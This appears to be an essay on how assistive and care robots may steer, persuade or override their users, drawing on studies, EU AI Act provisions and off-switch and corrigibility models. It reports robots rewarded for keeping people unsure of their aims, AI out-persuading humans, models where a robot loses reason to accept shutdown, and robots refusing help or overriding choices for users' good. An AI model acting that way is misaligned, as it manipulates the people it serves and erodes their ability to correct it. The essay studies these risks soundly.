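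Each participant met this unpredictable drone 25 times and one using the older method 25 times. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away, which Sagheb and colleagues take as evidence that it got people to yield. But they had changed the rule for when the drone backs away, and a drone that sometimes waits until a person is very close may back away less even if people walk exactly as before. The older drone spent more time backing away in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not significant, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the driving study that influence fades.

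The researchers then had 20 college-age drivers face three versions of the robot car, with 30 encounters on a highway and 30 at an intersection for each version. The first car used the older method, the second used the same method with random noise added to its movements, and the third used a nearly complete form of the new framework. All three slowed people down at first, but only the third kept doing so. In both settings, drivers made significantly less progress around the third car than around either of the others. The third car also had fewer collisions at the intersection, but on the highway it had about as many as the second.

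Random noise was therefore not enough to preserve the influence. Participants rated the new car as the hardest to predict, even though its reward contained no term for uncertainty. They also agreed more strongly that they had changed their driving in response to it, so they knew it was affecting them, but they couldn't anticipate it well enough to get round it. An account of manipulation based only on whether people notice an influence would miss this.

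The drone fits Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation unusually well. They require that someone intends the influence to be hidden, and the drone's designers wrote that concealment into its reward function. Participants could see the drone coming and knew they were in an experiment, but its reward rose as they became less sure of its purpose.

These robots served their own tasks, and people had good reason to resist them. An assistive arm that steers its user away from a bottle it would drop is different, because a user who works out what the arm is doing may be glad to go along. Lasting influence is most likely to depend on people not understanding the robot when they would resist if they did. So if a designer finds that an assistive arm steers better when its user can't tell what it is doing, the designer should suspect that the user doesn't share the arm's goal.

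### When the robot can talk

Speech lets a robot explain its reasons, which arm movements can only hint at, but it also gives the robot far more ways to manipulate people. A drifting arm mostly affects the user's beliefs about which bottle is within reach, while a talking robot can lie, flatter, express disappointment, or bring up whichever true fact worries the user most.

Software is already very good at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Debating and fundraising are very different from choosing a bottle, and nobody in those settings relied on the persuader to help them drink. But a robot arm can run the same kind of language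 model and have the same conversation with its user several times a day.

Physical robots can also sway people, with or without good reasons. In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess* (2019), Saunderson and Nejat had 200 people estimate the number of jelly beans in a jar while small humanoid robots tried to influence their answers. Emotional appeals and logical arguments were among the most persuasive approaches. A designer who trained a robot only to win agreement would therefore have little reason to prefer logical arguments to emotional appeals, which is the indifference Klenk describes.

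Older people's responses matter most here, since many will need such help. Fasola and Matarić (2013) compared a physical robot exercise coach with an on-screen version in a study of 33 older adults, who preferred the physical robot. People can enjoy a robot's company without giving way to it, but an appeal to affection can only work on someone who feels some. Borenstein and Arkin's child-minding robot, which looks disappointed when children don't share, would make the same kind of appeal to people who are less able to see through it.

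### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

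Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The technique doesn't have to be hidden or deceptive. Most users of assistive arms have a disability, so the ban protects them directly. It might apply to a controller like the one Nikolaidis and colleagues built, which persists longer with people who seem likely to give way. If a user yields because their hand is weak, the controller in effect exploits the disability, even if nobody intended it to.

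Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on factors such as how severe and reversible it is, how vulnerable the people are, and whether small effects add up. The guidelines also note that a system can use manipulative techniques it learned in training, even if its provider didn't intend this. On that point the law is broader than the accounts of Susser and colleagues or Noggle, and it could cover the arm that learned to tremble.

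Most well-meant steering still falls outside the ban because it does no significant harm. An arm that pretends to have difficulty so that its user takes the lighter bottle manipulates the user under all three philosophical accounts, but the user gets a drink and avoids a spill. Under the Act's recitals, the ban should also not affect lawful medical practices, such as physical rehabilitation, when they meet legal and medical standards. A rehabilitation robot that coaxes a patient into using a weak hand would normally fall outside the ban for this reason.

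Good intentions alone are not a defence. The guidelines give the example of a chatbot intended to promote a healthy lifestyle, which can fall under the ban if it exploits people's weaknesses and gets some of them to exercise dangerously, without rest or water. An assistive arm that steered its user away from their medicine because it mistook the bottle for alcohol could raise the same issue if the software used deception to do so. If the arm only misread the label, the ban on manipulation would be the wrong law to invoke, and product safety rules would matter more.

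The ban therefore sets a minimum. It says little about an arm that gently and deceptively arranges someone's mornings for years without hurting them.

### Disclosure, consent and override

Disclosure is the obvious remedy for hidden influence. Following Susser and colleagues' point about cigarette packets, the user needs to know that the arm sometimes pulls on purpose, what it is pulling toward, and whose interests that serves, but doesn't need to understand the planner. "This arm leans toward bottles it can hold safely" would be enough, if it were true and complete.

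Such a notice may not protect people. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues had people fill in a hypothetical form about the medical care they would want if they became too ill to decide, with some answers selected by default. The defaults still influenced people's choices when the researchers told them about the defaults, either before they filled in the form or afterwards with a chance to revise it. By contrast, the drivers in Sagheb and colleagues' study learned to resist without receiving a notice.

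The drivers had a score to protect and dozens of chances to try something else, while people filling in an unfamiliar form may have had no firm preference. If that explains the difference, disclosure helps most when people already know what they want and can act on it. It would help undecided users less, and they are the people Pandya and colleagues' robot is designed to lead.

Disclosure would also rule out some methods. A designer can't tell users what the drone is trying to do and also reward it for keeping them unsure. Disclosure creates no such conflict for an arm that leans toward bottles it can hold safely, since the user may want a safe grip as much as the designer does.

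Consent to steering requires more than ticking a box when the arm arrives. A useful consent form would name the goals the robot may change and the methods it may use, such as speaking or slowing down, and the user would be asked to renew it after living with the arm for a while. Steering should be off by default, since many people never change default settings.

An easy override protects people from coercion more than from manipulation. It lets them resist a strong pull, but it doesn't help someone who thinks they are causing the drift themselves. People may also fail to use an override they know about. *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016) describes a staged fire in which all 26 participants followed a robot through a smoky building, even though they could have left the way they came in. Half of them had seen the same robot navigate badly a few minutes earlier. An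 emergency is an extreme case, but it shows that people who are free to ignore a robot may still follow it instead of using their own judgment.

For an assistive arm, the override also has to suit the user's physical abilities. An override that takes most people one button press may take several mode changes for someone using a sip-and-puff device, and each one makes it more tempting to accept the robot's suggestion. A sensible rule would be that refusing a suggestion should never take more effort than accepting it. Designers could measure this with each user by counting the inputs each choice requires.

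Researchers could also test whether a robot arm still influences users who understand how it steers them. They would tell half the users exactly when and why the arm steers, and tell the other half only that it may disagree with them. If both groups kept following the arm's lead for several weeks, its influence probably wouldn't depend on ignorance. If only the informed users stopped, the researchers could ask them what they had learned that changed their minds.

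## Who is the better judge of the goal

People who know exactly how a robotic arm steers them may still follow it because they think its judgment is better than theirs. It is better on some questions, such as how much a bottle weighs or which grasp will hold. But the person knows what the task is for. They may want the left bottle first, for example, because they will open it for guests.

Which bottle should go first depends on both kinds of knowledge. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the left bottle will slip, and 75% sure that its user would prefer the one on the right if they knew this. If steering is correct only when both are true, the robot should be about 0.95 × 0.75 = 71% confident in steering. Perfect sensors would raise this only to 75%, because the remaining doubt is about the user's preference.

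### How sure a robot should be

Here is an invented example of how much confidence steering requires. Suppose steering gains the person 1 when the robot is right and loses them 3 when it is wrong. If p is the probability that the robot is right, steering pays on average when:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 > 0, which means p > 0.75

The robot that was 71% confident should therefore leave the goal alone. If the harm from a mistake were 19 instead of 3, because the person might miss a dose of medicine, the robot would need to be more than 95% confident.

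This calculation leaves out autonomy. If being steered makes the person worse off by c, whether or not the robot is right, the threshold becomes (3 + c)/4. With c = 0.4 it is 85%, and with c = 1 steering would bring no net benefit even if the robot were certain to be right. Someone who agrees with Mill would set c high when the robot would replace the person's goal, and lower when it would correct how they pursue it.

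The threshold also applies to how often the robot is right, which may differ from how confident it is. A robot that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time would pass the test and leave the person worse off by 0.2 on average each time it steered.

### Why an unsure robot should ask

The robot can often do better by proposing its plan and waiting than by steering the person or staying silent. Researchers study this choice with assistance games, models in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's payoff but only the person knows what that payoff is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple version in which the robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person allow it or switch the robot off. Waiting helps because a person who judges well blocks only the actions that would make them worse off.

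With the payoffs above, a robot that is 80% sure gains 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by acting. If it asks a person who always answers correctly, it gains 0.8, because the person stops it in the bad cases. If the person answers wrongly with probability e, asking is worth:

0.8 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 3 × e = 0.8 − 1.4e

Asking is better than acting until the person is wrong 43% of the time, but a robot that is 99% sure should stop asking once the person is wrong about 3% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no doubt about the payoff should defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise shows that, under several models of imperfect judgment, a robot must be uncertain to have any reason to defer to people who make mistakes.

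A designer can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less helpful, and its helpfulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

They also give a case where deferring would be wrong. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They add that this argument wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose reasoning is sound. But software that estimated a person's judgment from their joystick errors would mistake poor hand control for poor judgment, and would defer least to the people with the weakest control of their hands.

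The model treats answering the robot as effortless, but a reply takes effort for someone using a sip-and-puff device. If that effort counted as a loss of 0.7 in the example, the robot that was 80% sure would do better by acting without asking. Designers would help the person more by making replies easier than by having the robot stop asking.

### When each side knows something

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows, which isn't true of a bottle's weight. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, a software assistant has some code that will delete a person's unwanted files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the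 code has these payoffs:

| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, the person should agree only on version 2, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, for an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So a helper with private knowledge sometimes has a reason not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person.

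But if the assistant says which code it has, the person can make the right choice every time, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the whole decision. In the bottle example, this favours letting the person decide, because the robot can report a weight in one sentence but the person could hardly list everything they care about. The proof assumes a rational person, a single decision and answers that take no time or effort. Garber and colleagues also show that when the two sides can share only part of what they know, communication can make a robot that acts optimally defer less.

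*Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that estimates where a person thinks things are, compares this with what it has seen, and uses a language model to pick out the mistakes that matter for the person's current activity. It then tells the person about those objects. For example, it would tell someone about to cook that the pan has moved, and that person could still decide to cook something else.

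### Orders and preferences

People also give orders that don't match what they want. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that carries out every order with one that infers the person's preferences from all their orders so far and does what those preferences favour. In their model, each option has features, such as weight and distance, and the person's preferences say how much each feature counts. They define the second robot's advantage as:

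advantage = average of (value of the robot's choice − value of what the person ordered)

If the robot's model is correct and it uses the evidence as well as possible, this advantage is provably never negative, and it is positive unless the person's orders are always the best ones. The robot gains only when it disobeys. For example, someone who has asked for the lighter bottle on nine evenings probably cares about weight, so a request for the heavier one on the tenth may be a slip.

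The result can reverse when the robot's model leaves something out. If the heavier bottle holds medicine and the model has no feature for a bottle's contents, the robot will treat a sensible order as a mistake. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the obedient one.

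Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect the problem. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the preferences it infers from that order alone would have led it to the same choice. If the robot has the right features, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the robot is probably missing features and should go on obeying. In simulation, this check improved the robots that had missing features and didn't harm the others. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

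Even the favourable result supports only limited steering. The person's own preferences define a good outcome, so the robot can correct a slip but has no standard for calling the person's ends mistaken.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that errors in a robot's model of value can also remove its reason to obey a command to shut down. He argues for systems that would obey such commands even if most of the model were wrong, for instance by relying on one small, verified part. An assistive arm could have a stop button that cuts power to the motors regardless of what the planner has calculated.

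### A robot that the person can correct

A robot can start with such a strong belief about a person's goal that nothing the person does will change it in time. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks and have one block each left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 0.2, and a person who wants A puts their block at the side.

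A standard robot assumes that everyone who wants A would do this, and so would half of those who want B. It compares 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for A with 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for B, so its probability for A rises only to one third. It therefore puts its own block on top, and the person gets shape B. If the person had put their block on top, that would have ruled out A, so no move would have got them what they wanted.

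Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. In the block example, someone who wanted B would put their block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean A. They prove that if every goal has its own signalling move, and the person loses nothing by signalling, the person and robot do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The robot is then "corrigible", meaning that the person can correct it whatever it believed at first. The proof assumes that the robot has a complete list of goals and that the person signals with perfect rationality. Apart from the proof, the only evidence is a computed version of the block example, with no participants.

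Real people may just build, without trying to signal their goal to the robot. If those who want B choose at random between two equally good moves, half of them will put their block at the side, and the new robot will wrongly conclude that they want A. If 20% of people want A, in line with the starting belief of 0.2, the new robot would fail 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of people, while the standard robot would fail only the 20% who want A.

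*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) had already shown this problem in a general form by proving that a robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching never does better than one that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour. Milli and Dragan tested both kinds of robot on the routes that 60 people took through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. The robot that assumed ordinary behaviour was slightly more accurate even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that their robot still responds more to what the person does, which gives the person more control over the result. This helps users who have learned how the robot interprets their behaviour, so designers should teach users that convention before relying on it.

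### When judgment is impaired or disputed

These models treat mistakes as occasional slips by someone who knows what they want, but dementia can affect people's understanding of the choice itself. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, capacity is assessed one decision at a time. The person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice, and an unwise decision doesn't by itself show a lack of capacity. Someone may therefore be able to choose a drink but not to weigh the risks of a new drug.

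A robotic arm that sees only an unusual choice can't answer those questions. A person who pushes a pill away may have forgotten what it is for, or may remember that it makes them sick. The robot can say what the pill is, offer it again later, and contact someone the person has agreed to involve, but it should not decide for itself that the refusal is invalid.

Families may want the robot to do more. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) describes a study of people caring for relatives with dementia. These carers found it hard to restrict someone they loved, so they wanted robots to act as neutral third parties and make the person take medicine, exercise or stop eating unhealthy food. Such a robot would enforce the carers' decisions, so it would be neutral only in the sense that nobody had to feel responsible for the restriction.

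A request for alcohol is different if the person has the capacity to decide, because the dignity of risk applies as much to a glass of wine as to a heavy bottle. The robot could still warn them that the wine interacts with their medicine. When the Open Roboethics initiative, a research group, polled the public on whether a care robot should bring a drink to an alcoholic, the answers depended on who owned the robot. Ownership seems a poor guide, because lending someone a robotic arm doesn't give a health service a say over what they drink.

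In rehabilitation, helping a person with an immediate goal can make a later one harder to reach. *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?* (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016) uses the fictional case of Marie, who is 78 and has leg ulcers that will heal better if she moves. Her nurse wants her to walk to the kitchen and let the robot carry the drink back. Marie is afraid of falling, so she stays in her chair and sends the robot to get the drink. If it obeys, she gets her drink but may lose some of her ability to walk.

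The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper would leave the decision to Marie. In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), they list six values for care robots: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They give autonomy priority for older people who have capacity, because age alone doesn't reduce an adult's right to run their own life. On this view, the robot may encourage Marie to walk but should fetch the drink if she still refuses.

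Relational accounts of autonomy, such as those collected in Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's *Relational Autonomy* (2000), hold that people develop and keep the ability to direct their own lives partly through their relationships with others. Marie's refusal may come from fear and from having nobody to walk beside her. If so, a robot that promptly fetches every drink leaves her alone with the problem. On these accounts, respecting her autonomy would include helping her become confident enough to have a real choice.

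This is a good reason to offer Marie more support, but using it to justify withholding the drink would be dangerous. If carers can dismiss a refusal whenever they think fear produced it, they can dismiss almost any refusal. Marie could have someone to walk with her and still get her drink on days she says no.

### What older people and carers say

Bedaf and colleagues discussed Marie's case in 21 focus groups in the Netherlands, Britain and France, with 55 older people, 30 informal carers and 37 professionals. Most of the older participants thought the user should stay in control, even when others disapproved of the decision. Carers and professionals broadly agreed, but made exceptions for people with cognitive impairments, and some professionals also made exceptions for safety.

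The researchers recruited only older people without cognitive decline, so they did not hear from the people whose choices the carers were most willing to override. Participants were also discussing a fictional woman, and someone who has relied on a robot for months might answer differently.

*Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People* (Draper, Sorell and colleagues, 2014) reports that the same groups accepted a good deal of persuasion. In one scenario, Frank, who is 89 and isolated, doesn't want to try an online fishing forum. Participants generally thought it acceptable to persuade him, even by having his daughter explore the forum in front of him "accidentally-on-purpose". Most didn't support outright coercion, but professional carers tended to oppose it because they thought it wouldn't work, which is a weaker objection than saying that Frank has a right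 to refuse. The groups also thought that only people can persuade, so their tolerance of the daughter's trick doesn't show that they would accept it from a robot.

In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked people to rate robots' responses to risky commands, such as an order to carry an overloaded crate. People trusted the robot most when it refused but offered an alternative, such as fetching a dolly. Kuzmenko and Shvai then used the ratings to build a simulation for training robots, in which some safety methods made the robots too cautious. Because the commands were dangerous to carry out, the ratings don't show that people would trust a robot that could safely bring a drink but refused for the user's own good.

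### Whose goal the robot serves

An assistance game counts only one person's payoff, but several people in a home may give the robot instructions. In another scenario from Draper and colleagues, Louis, who is 75, plays online poker through his robot and won't let it tell his carers when he falls. The carers want to reprogram it to block the poker and report the falls. One participant argued that if the robot is a carer, it should obey the person it cares for, and another replied that it should also do what that person needs.

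If a designer tries to satisfy everyone by adding up their wishes, the result depends on how much weight each person gets. In an invented example, having the robot fetch a drink is worth 3 to Marie and −4 to her nurse. With equal weights the total is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5, so the robot refuses. If Marie's weight is 0.6, the total is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2, and the robot fetches it. Marie could live with the robot for years without learning that its decision depended on a weight set in its software.

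Clinicians, relatives and the robot's maker can contribute relevant facts, but those facts don't give them authority over what the user should want. A clinician can tell the robot that walking helps ulcers heal, and a daughter can tell it that her father has fallen before. The robot can pass these facts on to the user. The maker knows when the arm's motors fail, so it can set a limit on what the arm lifts, and the robot must work within that limit. But if the maker set the limit far below what the arm can safely lift, to avoid lawsuits, it would be using a technical setting to make the user's decisions.

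Other people also have interests. In a third scenario, Nina, who is 70, is rude to her daughter and carers, and the robot refuses to cooperate until she behaves better. Her carers are entitled to object to abuse, and they can leave the room or complain to her directly. Having the robot withhold help she depends on is a punishment, and a harsh one if she is asking for water.

### Terms set in advance

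The person could settle many of these disputes beforehand by telling the robot when it may steer or refuse. Someone recovering from a stroke might say, "Don't fetch my morning coffee until I've tried to get it myself." Some of the older people in Bedaf and colleagues' groups already saw the robot as something they had agreed to, and one said, "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house." But specific instructions are much better evidence of consent than accepting a robot, especially if the alternative was a care home.

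Suppose they are tired one morning and order the robot to fetch the coffee anyway. If they have simply changed their mind, the earlier instruction has no special authority, since the same person is now deciding with more recent information. But if they can cancel the instruction at once, it won't help on the mornings it was meant for. They could choose a compromise in advance, such as a ten-minute delay before a cancellation takes effect. No delay should apply to stopping the arm or to requests for things like water and medicine.

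The case for following a person's earlier instructions is stronger when the person foresaw a temporary loss of judgment. Dutch mental-health law lets psychiatric patients write directives that authorise treatment during a future crisis even if they object at the time. Similarly, a user might ask a robot not to pour them more whisky once they are drunk.

The robot would then have to recognise drunkenness. Suppose the user is drunk on 5% of evenings, and the software detects this 90% of the time but raises a false alarm on 10% of sober evenings. The probability of a correct alarm on any evening is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. Only about a third of the alarms would be correct, far below the 75% in the earlier example. The robot would do even worse with someone whose disability slurs their speech. The user could instead choose a signal that is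 easier to verify, such as a fixed number of glasses.

Dementia makes the problem harder because the person may never return to their earlier view. A lifelong teetotaller might instruct the robot never to serve them alcohol, then years later have dementia, forget the instruction, and happily ask for a beer with their friends. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the earlier wishes should govern such cases, because the person formed them while they could still judge what mattered in their life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this neglects the person as they are now, including their pleasures and fears. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that many people with dementia can still value things, even when they can no longer plan how to get them.

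The reasons for following an earlier instruction are weaker when it requires the robot to act on someone who is resisting. Declining to pour a beer disappoints the person, but pushing a spoon toward their mouth after they have turned away would frighten them, even if they had agreed to it in advance. A sensible limit is that earlier instructions may permit a robot to decline or delay some kinds of help, but never to use force. If the person keeps objecting, someone who knows them should review the instruction, because the robot can't tell whether the objection comes from confusion or a new preference.

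### What would justify trusting the robot

A robot could earn some authority in a narrow domain by being right in ways that others can check. Before a robot arm steers people away from bottles it expects to drop, its maker should show how often those predictions are correct. Eleven correct predictions in a row would be just enough to rule out an accuracy of 75% or less at the 5% significance level, since 0.75¹¹ is about 0.04. Ruling out 95% or less would take 59 in a row. The tests should use the objects and lighting in real homes, and a good record with bottles wouldn't carry over to medicine.

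Steering can hide the robot's mistakes. If the arm always avoids a bottle it expects to drop, nobody finds out whether the bottle would have fallen. To check, researchers would have to let the arm follow the person's choice in some randomly chosen cases where a mistake would do little harm, such as lifting a plastic bottle of water over a towel, and record what happens.

They should also compare the robot's choices with those of people who have heard its warning. If the robot does no better, a warning is enough.

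The robot also needs a record of correctly predicting what its user cares about. Researchers could ask people what matters to them in a task before the robot suggests anything, and check how often it predicts their answers. They should report the results separately for people with tremors, speech impairments or dementia, because a robot with a good average could still misread the people who depend on it most.

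There is no comparable test for goals. We can check whether a bottle slipped, but no later event would prove a robot's judgment that its user should care less about clearing the table themselves and more about finishing before lunch.
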